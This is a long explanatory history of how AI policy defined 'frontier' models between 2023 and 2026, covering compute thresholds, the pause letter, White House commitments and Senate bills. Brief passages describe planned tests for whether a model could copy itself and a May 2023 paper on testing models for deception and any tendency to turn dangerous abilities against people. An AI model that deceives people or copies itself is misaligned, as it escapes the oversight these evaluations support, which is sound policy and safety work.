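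Earlier proposals used other units, such as dollars. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, speaking for himself, suggested export controls on "frontier AI models" in an April 2023 list quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He thought it might be simplest to define these models by a compute budget, such as what $1 billion could buy at the time. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar, that comes to 10^27 FLOP, ten times the figure in the July paper, on which Muehlhauser commented. His list also shows that the term "frontier AI models" was in use before July, although Anderljung and Korinek later wrote that they had introduced it.

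An unsigned and undated proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, is closer to Matheny's April testimony. It recommends licences for gathering more than 1,000 chips and for training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations, and suggests 100 billion parameters as a possible trigger for reviewing a model's release. Matheny used the same three figures. The proposal refers to the NTIA's "recent" consultation, so it probably dates from the spring of 2023.

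Unlike Matheny, the proposal's author explained the figure for training runs, describing 10^27 bit operations as "just beyond the current frontier" and costing more than $10 million. Because the proposal has no named author or date, it is impossible to say whether it influenced Matheny or the reverse. Its author used the same reasoning as the July paper, choosing a number larger than the compute of any earlier training run.

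In the interview, Anderljung called 10^26 the number "we point to", which made it sound more settled than it was in the paper. He and his co-authors did not urge the government to adopt it. The day after the paper came out, Schuett and colleagues, including Anderljung, left the figure out of their recommendations to the White House.

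## The White House commitments of July 2023 and the spread of the term "frontier AI"

Matheny and the July paper each set a threshold at a round number of operations. Others in 2023 set theirs by comparison with models the public already knew. An open letter in March asked developers to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4. In July seven companies promised the White House extra care with models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others. These comparisons need no unit of measurement, and anyone who has used a chatbot can roughly understand them, but they are much harder to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet.

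### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. More than 31,000 people signed. The letter also quoted OpenAI's February suggestion that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of their compute, and argued that this point had come.

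The letter did not explain how a lab could tell whether its next model would be more powerful than GPT-4. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) addressed the objection that nobody knew what the phrase meant. The institute replied that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so the pause could apply to runs above some threshold. Elsewhere in the FAQs, it described the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4", although the letter had referred to models more powerful than GPT-4.

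A lab that wanted to judge before training whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4 had little choice but to compare compute, since it could count the operations in a planned run but could not test a model that did not exist yet. Even that comparison was uncertain, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's figure. In April, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI that GPT-4 had taken about 7,000 percent more compute than GPT-3. That works out at 2.2 × 10^25 operations, close to the figure people still use. A rival planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations would have exceeded GPT-4's compute on that estimate but fallen below it if the true figure were twice as high, and only OpenAI could have told the rival which was the case.

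The policy paper recommended that governments make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a risk assessment, and that independent auditors check models that were general-purpose or trained with a lot of compute. It did not propose a numerical threshold. For details on monitoring compute, it referred readers to the submission that Whittlestone, Clark and their co-authors had sent to the UK's compute review in 2022.

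It also recommended a national AI agency based on a proposal that Anton Korinek had published at Brookings in December 2021, a year and a half before he helped lead the July paper. As the Future of Life Institute described Korinek's plan, the agency would set its own threshold for oversight, for example by a level of compute or by the number of people a system affected. The campaign for a pause reached a far larger audience than the think tanks had, but its compute proposals came from the same small literature.

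No leading lab announced a pause, but OpenAI came close to meeting the letter's terms if Altman's Senate testimony about its plans for GPT-5 was accurate.

### How the White House got its commitments

In May 2023 the White House called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, later said in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) that the meeting was about the need for voluntary commitments. By his account, White House staff then worked with the companies on the text, and the companies returned in July to make the commitments. By then Amazon, Meta and Inflection, a startup that made a chatbot called Pi, had joined the original four.

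The White House sought voluntary commitments partly for speed. Jeff Zients, its chief of staff, said in June that regulation could be slow and that "we cannot afford to wait a year or two", according to Gulf News.

The same report, published shortly before the announcement, described a draft that applied to "the most powerful existing AI models" as well as to more capable future ones. The final text left existing models out. If the report described the draft accurately, someone narrowed the scope shortly before the announcement, which obviously benefited companies with models already on sale. But the evidence is one journalist's possibly imprecise paraphrase of an unpublished document, and Buchanan did not mention any such change.

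### A clause that covered no existing model

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published on 21 July, contains eight commitments and a short statement of scope. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document describes these as more powerful than any model released by then, including GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The list includes no model from Meta or Inflection, although Meta had released Llama 2 three days earlier.

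Five of the eight commitments depend on this clause:

- Companies would have insiders and outside experts attack new models before major public releases. The tests would look for help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, for hacking ability, for bias, and for whether a model could copy itself.
- They would protect the weights of unreleased models, meaning the files of parameters that make a model work, from thieves and from their own staff.
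- They would reward outsiders who found flaws.
- They would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.
- They would publish reports on what each significant new model could and could not do.

The other three concern information sharing, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. They do not depend on how powerful a model is.

The companies did not promise to test or label any product they were already selling when the commitments were announced. CNAS (2023) pointed out that the commitments did not cover models only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently did not cover narrower systems. Under the commitments, OpenAI could keep selling DALL-E 2 without marking its images and did not have to test GPT-4 again.

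The word "current" was also ambiguous. If it meant July 2023, the threshold would stay fixed and nearly every leading model would exceed it within a year or two. If the threshold moved with the industry, the clause would cover only models that set a new record, and would never apply to a company that stayed slightly behind the leader. In November 2023 Inflection announced Inflection-2, which it presented as second only to GPT-4. On either reading, Inflection's commitments from four months earlier did not require it to test that model.

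Not all companies used this latitude. Buchanan said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published lengthy reports on their tests with every major release since. That is some evidence that the promises mattered, but it is hard to know how much. The New York Times reported that experts thought the companies were already doing most of what they had promised, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*.

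### Why a looser line was good enough here

The commitments on testing and reporting took effect when a company released a model. By then, its developer could compare its performance with GPT-4's. This mostly removed the pause letter's difficulty of having to judge a model before training. The difficulty remained only for the commitment to protect unreleased weights, a promise that a company would need to keep from the moment training produced weights worth stealing.

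Under the White House commitments, each company could decide for itself whether a new model was more powerful "overall" than existing ones, even if the model wrote better code than GPT-4 but handled Hindi and Swahili worse. Under a law with fines, the developer and the regulator would have argued over which tests to use and how to weight them, and a court would have had to decide. A company could also have complained, with good reason, that it had no way to know beforehand whether the law applied to it. Counting training operations avoids these disputes, which is the main reason drafters of binding rules accepted a cruder measure.

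The promises were so vague that they constrained the companies little. The New York Times called them "largely the lowest common denominator" and noted that each company could interpret them differently. Zients said of the companies that "they can't grade their own homework here", according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Meta, Others to Unveil AI Safeguards Amid Biden Push*. Outside testing partly met that standard, but each company still decided which of its models needed it.

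The promises had some legal weight, since the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a firm that deceives consumers by breaking its public commitments. A case over this clause would have been difficult, because the commission would have had to prove that a model was more powerful overall than its rivals. Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights said the commitments were unenforceable and that Congress therefore had to legislate promptly. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) compared the commitments to the Obama administration's light touch with social media companies, a friendly relationship that later soured.

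The White House presented the arrangement as temporary. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, so the rough line between covered and uncovered models only had to last until then.

### Eight more companies and a different comparison

On 12 September eight more companies made commitments: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a bridge to government action and said an executive order was on its way. It also listed 20 governments that the administration had consulted, including Japan, the UK, Kenya and Chile.

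The July clause would have had little effect on this group, because none of the eight had a general model to rival GPT-4. Most could have signed and then had no model in scope for years. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), therefore changed the comparison and covers generative models that are more powerful overall than the best one the signing company has already made.

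This gave each company commitments to meet whenever it improved on its own best model. It also meant that the threshold no longer depended on danger to the public. If Cohere and Google had released equally capable models that autumn, Cohere might have been committed to outside testing while Google was not, because Google had signed in July under the other clause. A company that used only other firms' models had no model of its own to compare against. The change makes sense as a way to spread good practices through an industry, but it would have been a poor way to identify the most dangerous models.

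### How "frontier" became the usual word

The July commitments use "frontier" to mean the level that the best released models had reached, and call for extra care with models beyond that level. Other documents from that year use the word for the models themselves.

The word "frontier" was in circulation by spring. The institute behind the pause letter wrote in its answers to critics that the pause concerned only "frontier runs", though it kept updating that page and may have added the phrase after March. Muehlhauser referred to frontier AI models in his April list.

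In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors, gave a fuller definition. The paper proposed that developers test models, both during training and before release, for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack, deception and help with weapons, and separately for any tendency to use those abilities against people. It used the term "frontier" for the models that most deserved this testing, and defined them as models that were close to or above the average ability of the most capable existing models and that differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. More capable models could do harm in more ways, and people had less experience to draw on when predicting the harm from novel ones.

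Several of Shevlane's co-authors, including Whittlestone, Anderljung and Avin, also wrote the July paper, which replaced this comparison with a test of possible danger. The White House commitments followed two weeks later. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developing safety tests and sharing good practice. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien saw the forum as lending weight to the commitments, one of which was to set up or join such a body. They noted that Amazon, Meta and Inflection were missing from the forum. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

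The Forum defined frontier models as large-scale models that exceed the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks, and it limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy such models. Taken literally, the definition conflicts with the membership rule, because a deployed model is an existing model and cannot exceed the best of them. The founders presumably meant models that were ahead of the rest when released. The loose definition did no harm because the members themselves applied the rule.

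The British government adopted "frontier AI" as an official term. In April 2023 it announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding, and by September it had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name described a model's rank among its rivals rather than its type. The government also used the term for the international summit it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day.

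The 28 countries that signed the summit's closing declaration, including the United States and China, extended the term "frontier AI" to narrow systems whose abilities could cause harm. The July paper had left narrow models out of its definition.

| Document | Frontier models or systems, in brief | Did GPT-4 count in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and co-authors, May | Near or above the average of the most capable models, and new in scale, design or abilities | Yes |
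| July paper | Highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety | Not in its authors' view |
| White House, 21 July | Generative models more powerful overall than any yet released (the commitments' scope) | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, 26 July | Large-scale, broad models that exceed the most advanced existing ones | No, read literally |
| UK summit paper, October | Broad, highly capable models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Yes |
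| Summit declaration, November | The same, plus specialised systems that could cause harm | Yes |

The definitions differ on whether they include GPT-4, the best-known model of the year, though they look alike and officials and journalists often treated them as interchangeable. Because the British version includes the words "match or", a government using it can ask questions about models that people are already using. Without those words, it would have to wait for the next ones.

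### Near the best, or dangerous enough

Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Tim Fist of CNAS, who had co-written the July paper, ran a series of workshops that summer. They then described the disagreement as one between two meanings of "frontier AI". One covers models at or beyond the current cutting edge, and the other covers any model above a certain level of risk.

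A definition based on the cutting edge and one based on risk may cover nearly the same models at first, but the overlap shrinks over time. Suppose that in some year only the three best models can give serious help to someone making a pathogen. Both definitions cover those three. Four years later, a hundred cheaper models may be able to give the same help, though none is near the cutting edge any more. The risk definition would still cover these dangerous models, even though nobody would call them frontier, while the cutting-edge definition would exclude them all.

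Earlier compute proposals had differed in the same way. The threshold that Heim and Anderljung suggested in 2022 would have risen with the leading models, while the July paper's could have fallen as methods improved. A fixed threshold soon stops tracking either the leading models or the compute needed for a given capability.

Toner and Fist thought the cutting-edge definition was more workable because, in their view, the main problem in 2023 was that governments did not know what the most advanced models could do, and governments could learn the most from the newest models. They wanted developers to report each model's training compute, architecture, test results and security practices to a registry, and suggested making it illegal to sell, buy or use an unregistered model. They thought it was too early for licences or required safety tests because experts had not yet agreed on a set of tests.

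This seems right for a duty to report, where missing an older model matters little. It is less convincing for a duty to prevent harm, because a stolen or openly released model does not become safe when a better one appears. A government that adopted only the cutting-edge definition would still need other rules for less advanced models. Toner and Fist accepted that governments would probably have to manage both kinds of risk, perhaps under separate sets of rules.

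They thought compute was useful for identifying the models but not enough on its own. Developers would probably evade a compute threshold, they thought, much as people split large payments into smaller ones after the United States required banks to report transactions above $10,000. Workshop participants suggested also considering scores on standard tests, the money or energy spent on training, or the number of people using a model. Regulators could use these measures to add models that fell below a high compute threshold, or they could cover a wide range of models at first and let companies show that they deserved an exemption.

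### Whose interests the word served

Some critics thought that talk of the frontier suited the leading companies. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), described a worry that the regulation under discussion would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft over smaller firms. The term may also flatter these companies, since a company that says its product needs special rules because nothing else is as advanced is also advertising it. Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued in a 2024 article, *The harms of terminology*, that people should stop using "frontier AI", partly because it echoes colonial expansion.

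Altman had already given the Senate the usual reply to concerns about regulatory capture, that the burden of regulation should fall on the leading companies. That reply is convincing for a law with real duties but less convincing for the July commitments, which required nothing of the signatories for products they already sold. Toner and Fist took the danger of capture seriously, although they had ties to the industry themselves. Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and staff of Microsoft and OpenAI had given technical help to the workshops.

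The second complaint was that the focus on the frontier drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. The first work the pause letter cites is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days of the letter, the four publicly objected that it dwelt on imaginary powerful minds while real companies were exploiting workers, taking data and spreading biased text. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in a letter that the event had shut out the people AI affected most.

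The Future of Life Institute replied that it cared about both. It listed discrimination, misinformation and damage to jobs among harms that needed work, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for NIST's risk framework. Toner and Fist conceded that a government that regulated only the frontier would neglect discrimination and disinformation, because these harms do not mainly come from the most advanced systems.

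The scope clause of the White House commitments is better evidence in this dispute than any list of concerns, because almost every document of 2023 mentioned bias somewhere. The companies promised to test for bias and discrimination, but only in models more powerful than any yet released. The promise therefore did not cover a bank or employer using GPT-4 to screen applicants in August 2023. The critics were right about the effect of this limit, whatever the intent behind it. Their case against a separate rule for the most advanced models is weaker, since a government can have such a rule and also enforce discrimination law.

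### The term in law by 2026

Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier models by a fixed amount of training compute instead of comparing them with other models. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act refers to "systemic risk" instead of the frontier, sets a lower threshold of 10^25, and lets officials designate models below it because of their capabilities. Under the two state laws, even the most capable model in the world would not count as a frontier model if its developer trained it with fewer than 10^26 operations.

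## Senate frameworks and bills of 2023 for licensing advanced AI

The White House sought voluntary commitments in July 2023 partly because it expected Congress to take longer over binding rules. Senators made three main proposals for such rules that year. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published principles in June. In September, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for companies that develop advanced models. In November, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and four other senators introduced a bill about risky uses of AI. None of the three proposals used training compute to define its scope, although RAND's Matheny had suggested compute figures to both the Senate and the House by the end of June.

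### Schumer's principles and the Insight Forums

Schumer launched the SAFE Innovation framework on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The law firm Mintz (2023) listed its principles as security, accountability, protecting the country's foundations, explainability and innovation. These were goals for future laws on AI in general, so Schumer did not need to distinguish advanced models from others.

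Schumer left committee chairs to write the bills, according to Axios (2023). To inform their work, he planned AI Insight Forums for the autumn with AI developers, executives, scientists and national security experts. He thought hearings were essential but would not "on their own suffice", CIO Dive reported, because AI moved so quickly and Congress had so little experience of legislating on it.

The forums took place in private, so written statements are the main public record of what participants advised. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, submitted one. According to MIRI (2024), he warned of a significant chance that advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence unless people handled it with extreme care. Such a risk is a reason to regulate the most advanced models, but senators would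 still have needed a way to identify them.

### What witnesses said about where to draw the line

At the May hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley, the senior Republican on his subcommittee, had heard three suggestions for deciding which AI systems to regulate. Altman preferred to judge systems by their capabilities, Montgomery by how they were used, and Marcus by how many people they reached.

In June 2023, Dewey Murdick of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency or organisation "to license AI software". CSET later said of the Blumenthal–Hawley plan that lawmakers would have to define their terms before they could license developers properly.

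A licensing rule needs a clearer definition of which models it covers than a reporting rule does. A vague reporting rule can lead a company to file unnecessary paperwork, but a vague licensing rule may leave it waiting months for permission it does not need, or breaking the law by going ahead without a licence it does need.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, a short outline for a law, on 7 September. Besides licensing, it covered liability for harm, exports to adversaries, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. The text is available in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

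An "independent oversight body" would run the licensing system. Two groups of companies would have to register with it: those developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" and those developing "models used in high-risk situations (e.g., facial recognition)". To get a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for:

- managing risk
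- testing models before deployment
- governing its data
- reporting harmful incidents

The body could audit companies that applied for licences and would cooperate with other enforcers. Congress would consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. The body would also report on technological developments and AI's effects on employment.

The outline did not specify when a company would need its licence. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) described it as a licence to develop a model, which fits the senators' reference to companies "developing" them. But the testing condition applied only before deployment, which would also fit a licence to release a model. The difference would have mattered if someone stole a model between training and release, because the company would not yet have needed a release licence. The July paper *Frontier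 AI Regulation* used this case to justify licensing development.

The senators also did not specify what would happen if a model did badly in its tests. The licence depended on the company having a testing programme, so a company with a good programme might still have been free to release a dangerous model. Alstott's stricter proposal to the Senate later that month would have let the government hold such a model back.

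### GPT-4 as an example

Blumenthal and Hawley named GPT-4 in their framework, which made their intention clear to anyone who had used ChatGPT. The framework went further than most earlier proposals because it would have required OpenAI to get a licence for a product it was already selling. Altman had told senators that his proposed licence was not meant for existing models, and the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than GPT-4.

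The phrase was much less helpful to other developers. It gave GPT-4 only as an example, so they could not tell how far below GPT-4 the line fell. Claude 2 and PaLM 2 were general-purpose models and probably counted as sophisticated, though outsiders estimated that they had used only about a fifth and a third of GPT-4's compute, respectively. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, had used about an eighth, and a lawyer could reasonably have argued either way about whether it counted.

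It was also unclear how the phrase would apply as models improved. If "sophisticated" meant about as capable as GPT-4, more and more developers would have needed a licence as better methods made that capability cheaper. If it meant sophisticated for its time, a model like GPT-4 would eventually no longer have required one. Much the same choice, between covering dangerous models and covering leading ones, had come up at Toner and Fist's workshops that summer.

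On the same estimates, a threshold of 10^25 operations would have covered GPT-4 but none of the other three. Applying it to GPT-4, however, would have meant relying on an estimate. The senators did not explain why they gave no number. They may have meant to set one in a bill, since Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023).

A compute threshold could not have defined the "high-risk" category, because a facial recognition system can be risky at a tiny fraction of GPT-4's size. This part of the framework followed Montgomery's suggestion to the senators that they regulate uses of AI, and it placed the duty on whoever developed the model. That could be awkward for a developer that did not control how customers used its product. For example, a company selling face-matching software for sorting holiday photos might need a licence once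 a police force started using it.

### The dispute over licences

The main objection to a licensing agency was still regulatory capture. Hawley had raised it in May, when he suggested lawsuits instead, but four months later he proposed both an oversight body and lawsuits. The framework called for "strong conflict of interest rules to mitigate capture and revolving door concerns". It would also have let people harmed by AI sue companies, and clarified that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, did not protect AI.

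The conflict-of-interest rules would discourage an official from going easy on a company in the hope of a job there, but they would not help an agency that depended on the companies for its technical knowledge, or a startup that could not afford to comply. Lawsuits are a better safeguard against a captured agency, because a victim can sue whether or not the agency acts, but they usually come after the harm. They could also burden AI companies. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought the right to sue could lead to a spate of cases against them.

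The framework had no exemption for small firms or academics. A small developer of general-purpose models could have avoided licensing only if its models did not count as "sophisticated", and a small developer of facial recognition would have had no such protection. The July paper's suggested exemption for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have given the general-purpose developer much more certainty, but it would have been unsuitable for facial recognition.

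Supporters could point to industry backing. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted licences for models like GPT-4, endorsed the framework in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, which quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the plan "a strong and positive step". Smith's support is some evidence that a large developer could accept licensing. It would hardly have reassured anyone worried about regulatory capture, and Microsoft had itself asked for licences in May.

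Other senators wanted the government to do less. Thune said Congress should find "some basic rules of the road" that protected consumers, let entrepreneurs thrive and limited government intervention, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill from Thune, Capito, Wicker ramps up AI innovation, accountability* (2023). Blumenthal called the framework he had written with Hawley the first tough and comprehensive blueprint for "real, enforceable AI protections". Thune and Blumenthal were each promoting their own plan rather than answering each other, but they disagreed about whether a company should need the government's permission to offer a general-purpose model at all.

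### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

Thune, Klobuchar and their co-sponsors introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act on 15 November, about two weeks after President Biden's executive order had set compute thresholds. FedScoop (2023) called the bill "light-touch". Its main definitions, printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023), depend on what people use a system for.

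A "high-impact" system was one "specifically developed with the intended purpose of making decisions" that significantly affect a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. A "critical-impact" system was one "used or intended to be used" for decisions about criminal justice, running critical infrastructure, or collecting biometric data without consent. Both definitions also required that the system pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety, and both excluded systems used only by the Defense Department or an intelligence agency.

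Most duties would fall on deployers, the organisations that use or operate a system. Before using a high-impact system, a deployer would have to send the Commerce Department a report on the system's design and safety plans, and then another every year. Critical-impact systems would need risk assessments and certification.

GPT-4 would not have been a high-impact system, because OpenAI did not develop it specifically for decisions such as who gets a mortgage. A lender's tool built on GPT-4 might have been one. If an electricity company had used GPT-4 to help run the grid, GPT-4 could have become part of a critical-impact system, and the company would have had the deployer's duties. For ordinary use of ChatGPT, OpenAI would mainly have had to tell users that AI had generated the text.

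That last rule applied to websites and apps that use generative AI. To spare small businesses, it exempted any platform whose owner had no more than 500 employees, average yearly receipts below $50 million and personal data on fewer than a million people. The bill had no need for a threshold based on training operations, because it regulated how people used AI.

The bill defined a significant risk as one that was severe, intense, "high-probability" and long-lasting. Read literally, this would exclude a model with a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic. The definition fit unfair loan decisions much better than the rare disasters that had led Matheny and others to propose compute thresholds. The bill came closest to their concern in a section directing NIST, the standards agency, to develop best practices for detecting and understanding "anomalous behavior" in AI systems.

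Outside groups asked for both stricter and narrower rules. The Future of Life Institute wanted Congress to classify advanced general-purpose AI as critical-impact and to let the Commerce Secretary keep a system off the market if its risks were unacceptable. Jason Oxman of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised the bill in a statement that John Thune's office published, but asked that high-risk categories "focus on the uses of the technology, not the sector". Under that approach, software that books hospital appointments would not count as high-risk merely because a hospital used it.

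The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version of the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* on 31 July 2024 (LegiScan, 2023). The bill did not become law.

Neither the Blumenthal–Hawley framework nor the definitions in the Thune–Klobuchar bill contained a compute figure. Mintz wrote of "a flurry" of AI proposals that year, and a less prominent one may have included a figure. If so, it had no visible influence on later proposals, whose sponsors drew on the executive order.

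### Romney and colleagues bring in 10^26

On 16 April 2024 Mitt Romney of Utah, Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine sent a framework to Schumer and the other leaders of the Senate's AI working group. In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Reed's office described it as the first in Congress to deal only with the extreme risks of future advanced models. The framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks.

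The text, in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), defines a frontier model by two conditions, and a model has to meet both:

1. Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations.
2. It is either general-purpose, "broadly-capable" and able to do many different tasks, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

The senators took the number from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and said they would have it reviewed regularly as technology advanced. RAND witnesses had suggested the same number to both chambers in 2023, but the senators credited only the order.

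The second condition would exempt a huge model that only generated music. It would include a specialised biology model only if it also exceeded 10^26 operations. Because protein-folding models need far less compute than language models, the biology part of the condition would have covered very few models.

Duties would have applied at three stages. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing hardware for AI would have had to report big purchases and check who their customers were. Developers would have had to notify the government before they started training a frontier model, build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. They would then have needed a licence to release the model. The licence might have allowed open release if the model was low-risk, or limited a riskier model to vetted customers.

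This proposal was much closer to the July 2023 paper than to Blumenthal and Hawley's plan, and it addressed some of the objections to licensing better. Only companies able to afford an enormous training run would need a licence. The regulator could consider only safeguards against the four risks, so it could not gradually expand what developers had to prove. The drawback was that, by outsiders' estimates, no known model would have needed a licence at the time.

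The senators left open whether the regulator would be a new agency, the Commerce or Energy Department, or a committee drawn from several agencies, like the one that reviews foreign investment in American companies for security risks. The previous September, Alstott had suggested all of these to Romney except the committee.

The three proposals would have treated the same cases very differently:

| Case | Blumenthal–Hawley, 2023 | Thune–Klobuchar, 2023 | Romney and colleagues, 2024 |
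|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a public chatbot | Licence | Notice to users | Not covered |
| Small model built to screen loan applicants | Probably a licence | Yearly reports, if the risk is significant | Not covered |
| Police facial recognition without consent | Licence | Risk assessment and certification, if the risk is significant | Not covered, unless trained with more than 10^26 operations and general-purpose |
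| General-purpose chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Licence | Notice to users | Notice before training, licence before release |
| Biology model trained with 10^24 operations | Unclear | Probably not covered | Not covered |

A compute threshold could not simply replace the earlier definitions, as the rows for GPT-4 and loan screening show. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have done nothing for senators worried about discrimination or surveillance, and the Thune–Klobuchar bill would have done little for those worried about engineered pandemics.

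In September 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that used the same threshold, covering systems trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would fine a company at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. The bill was milder than a full licence because it did not require models to pass the tests, and it no longer covered GPT-4.

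### Definitions before Congress in late 2026

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress in early December 2026. The July text of one, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with higher revenue and AI spending would have more duties. Officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller models dangerous. Sara Jacobs's office announced another, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which refers to "frontier models" without giving a numerical threshold.

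## How the October 2023 executive order was drafted

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, between the release of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework and the introduction of the Thune–Klobuchar bill. Because an executive order is a presidential instruction to federal agencies, Biden did not have to wait for Congress. The order ran to more than 100 pages and covered subjects including discrimination, privacy and jobs. Only a few paragraphs of its section 4 tied duties to training compute. Officials have since spoken at length about why the White House acted on AI but have said very little about who wrote those paragraphs. Most of the evidence about their authorship comes from reporting about RAND and from a senator hostile to the order.

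### The officials in charge

In March 2023, Arati Prabhakar, the head of the White House science office OSTP, took a laptop into the Oval Office and demonstrated the new AI to Biden, according to Levy's *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. The chief of staff's office then took charge. In an Associated Press report that Fortune (2023) published on the day of the signing, chief of staff Jeff Zients recalled Biden telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace."

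Bruce Reed, Zients's deputy, led the work across government on both the July commitments and the order, according to *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*, an announcement by Common Sense Media, which later hired him. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor on leave, handled technology on the National Security Council before becoming special adviser on AI in June 2023. He told the Washington AI Network that Elizabeth Kelly was "a key partner in the executive order". Kelly later led the AI Safety Institute, which the government set up within NIST after the order.

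At Biden's request, former President Obama also gave input on the order to Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, according to TheBlaze's summary of what aides told NBC News.

The Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did the president's council of science advisers. Biden met technology executives and civil society groups. In San Francisco in June he told a room of advocates, "Take as long as you need." Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with harm that AI was already causing. On 26 October Biden reviewed the order with his aides in a meeting that lasted 70 minutes instead of the planned 30.

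These accounts explain why the order has provisions on labelling AI content. Reed told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard about software that could clone a voice from three seconds of sound. But nothing in the accounts connects Biden personally to training compute, so the reporting rules more likely came from his staff or from people advising them.

Buchanan had the longest public record on the subject. In a late 2025 interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said the scaling research of 2018 to 2020 had convinced him that computing power was central to AI. In 2020 he published an article urging policymakers to focus on computing power rather than data. In 2021 he joined a handful of White House officials who shared that view and spent the next two years putting the chip export controls in place.

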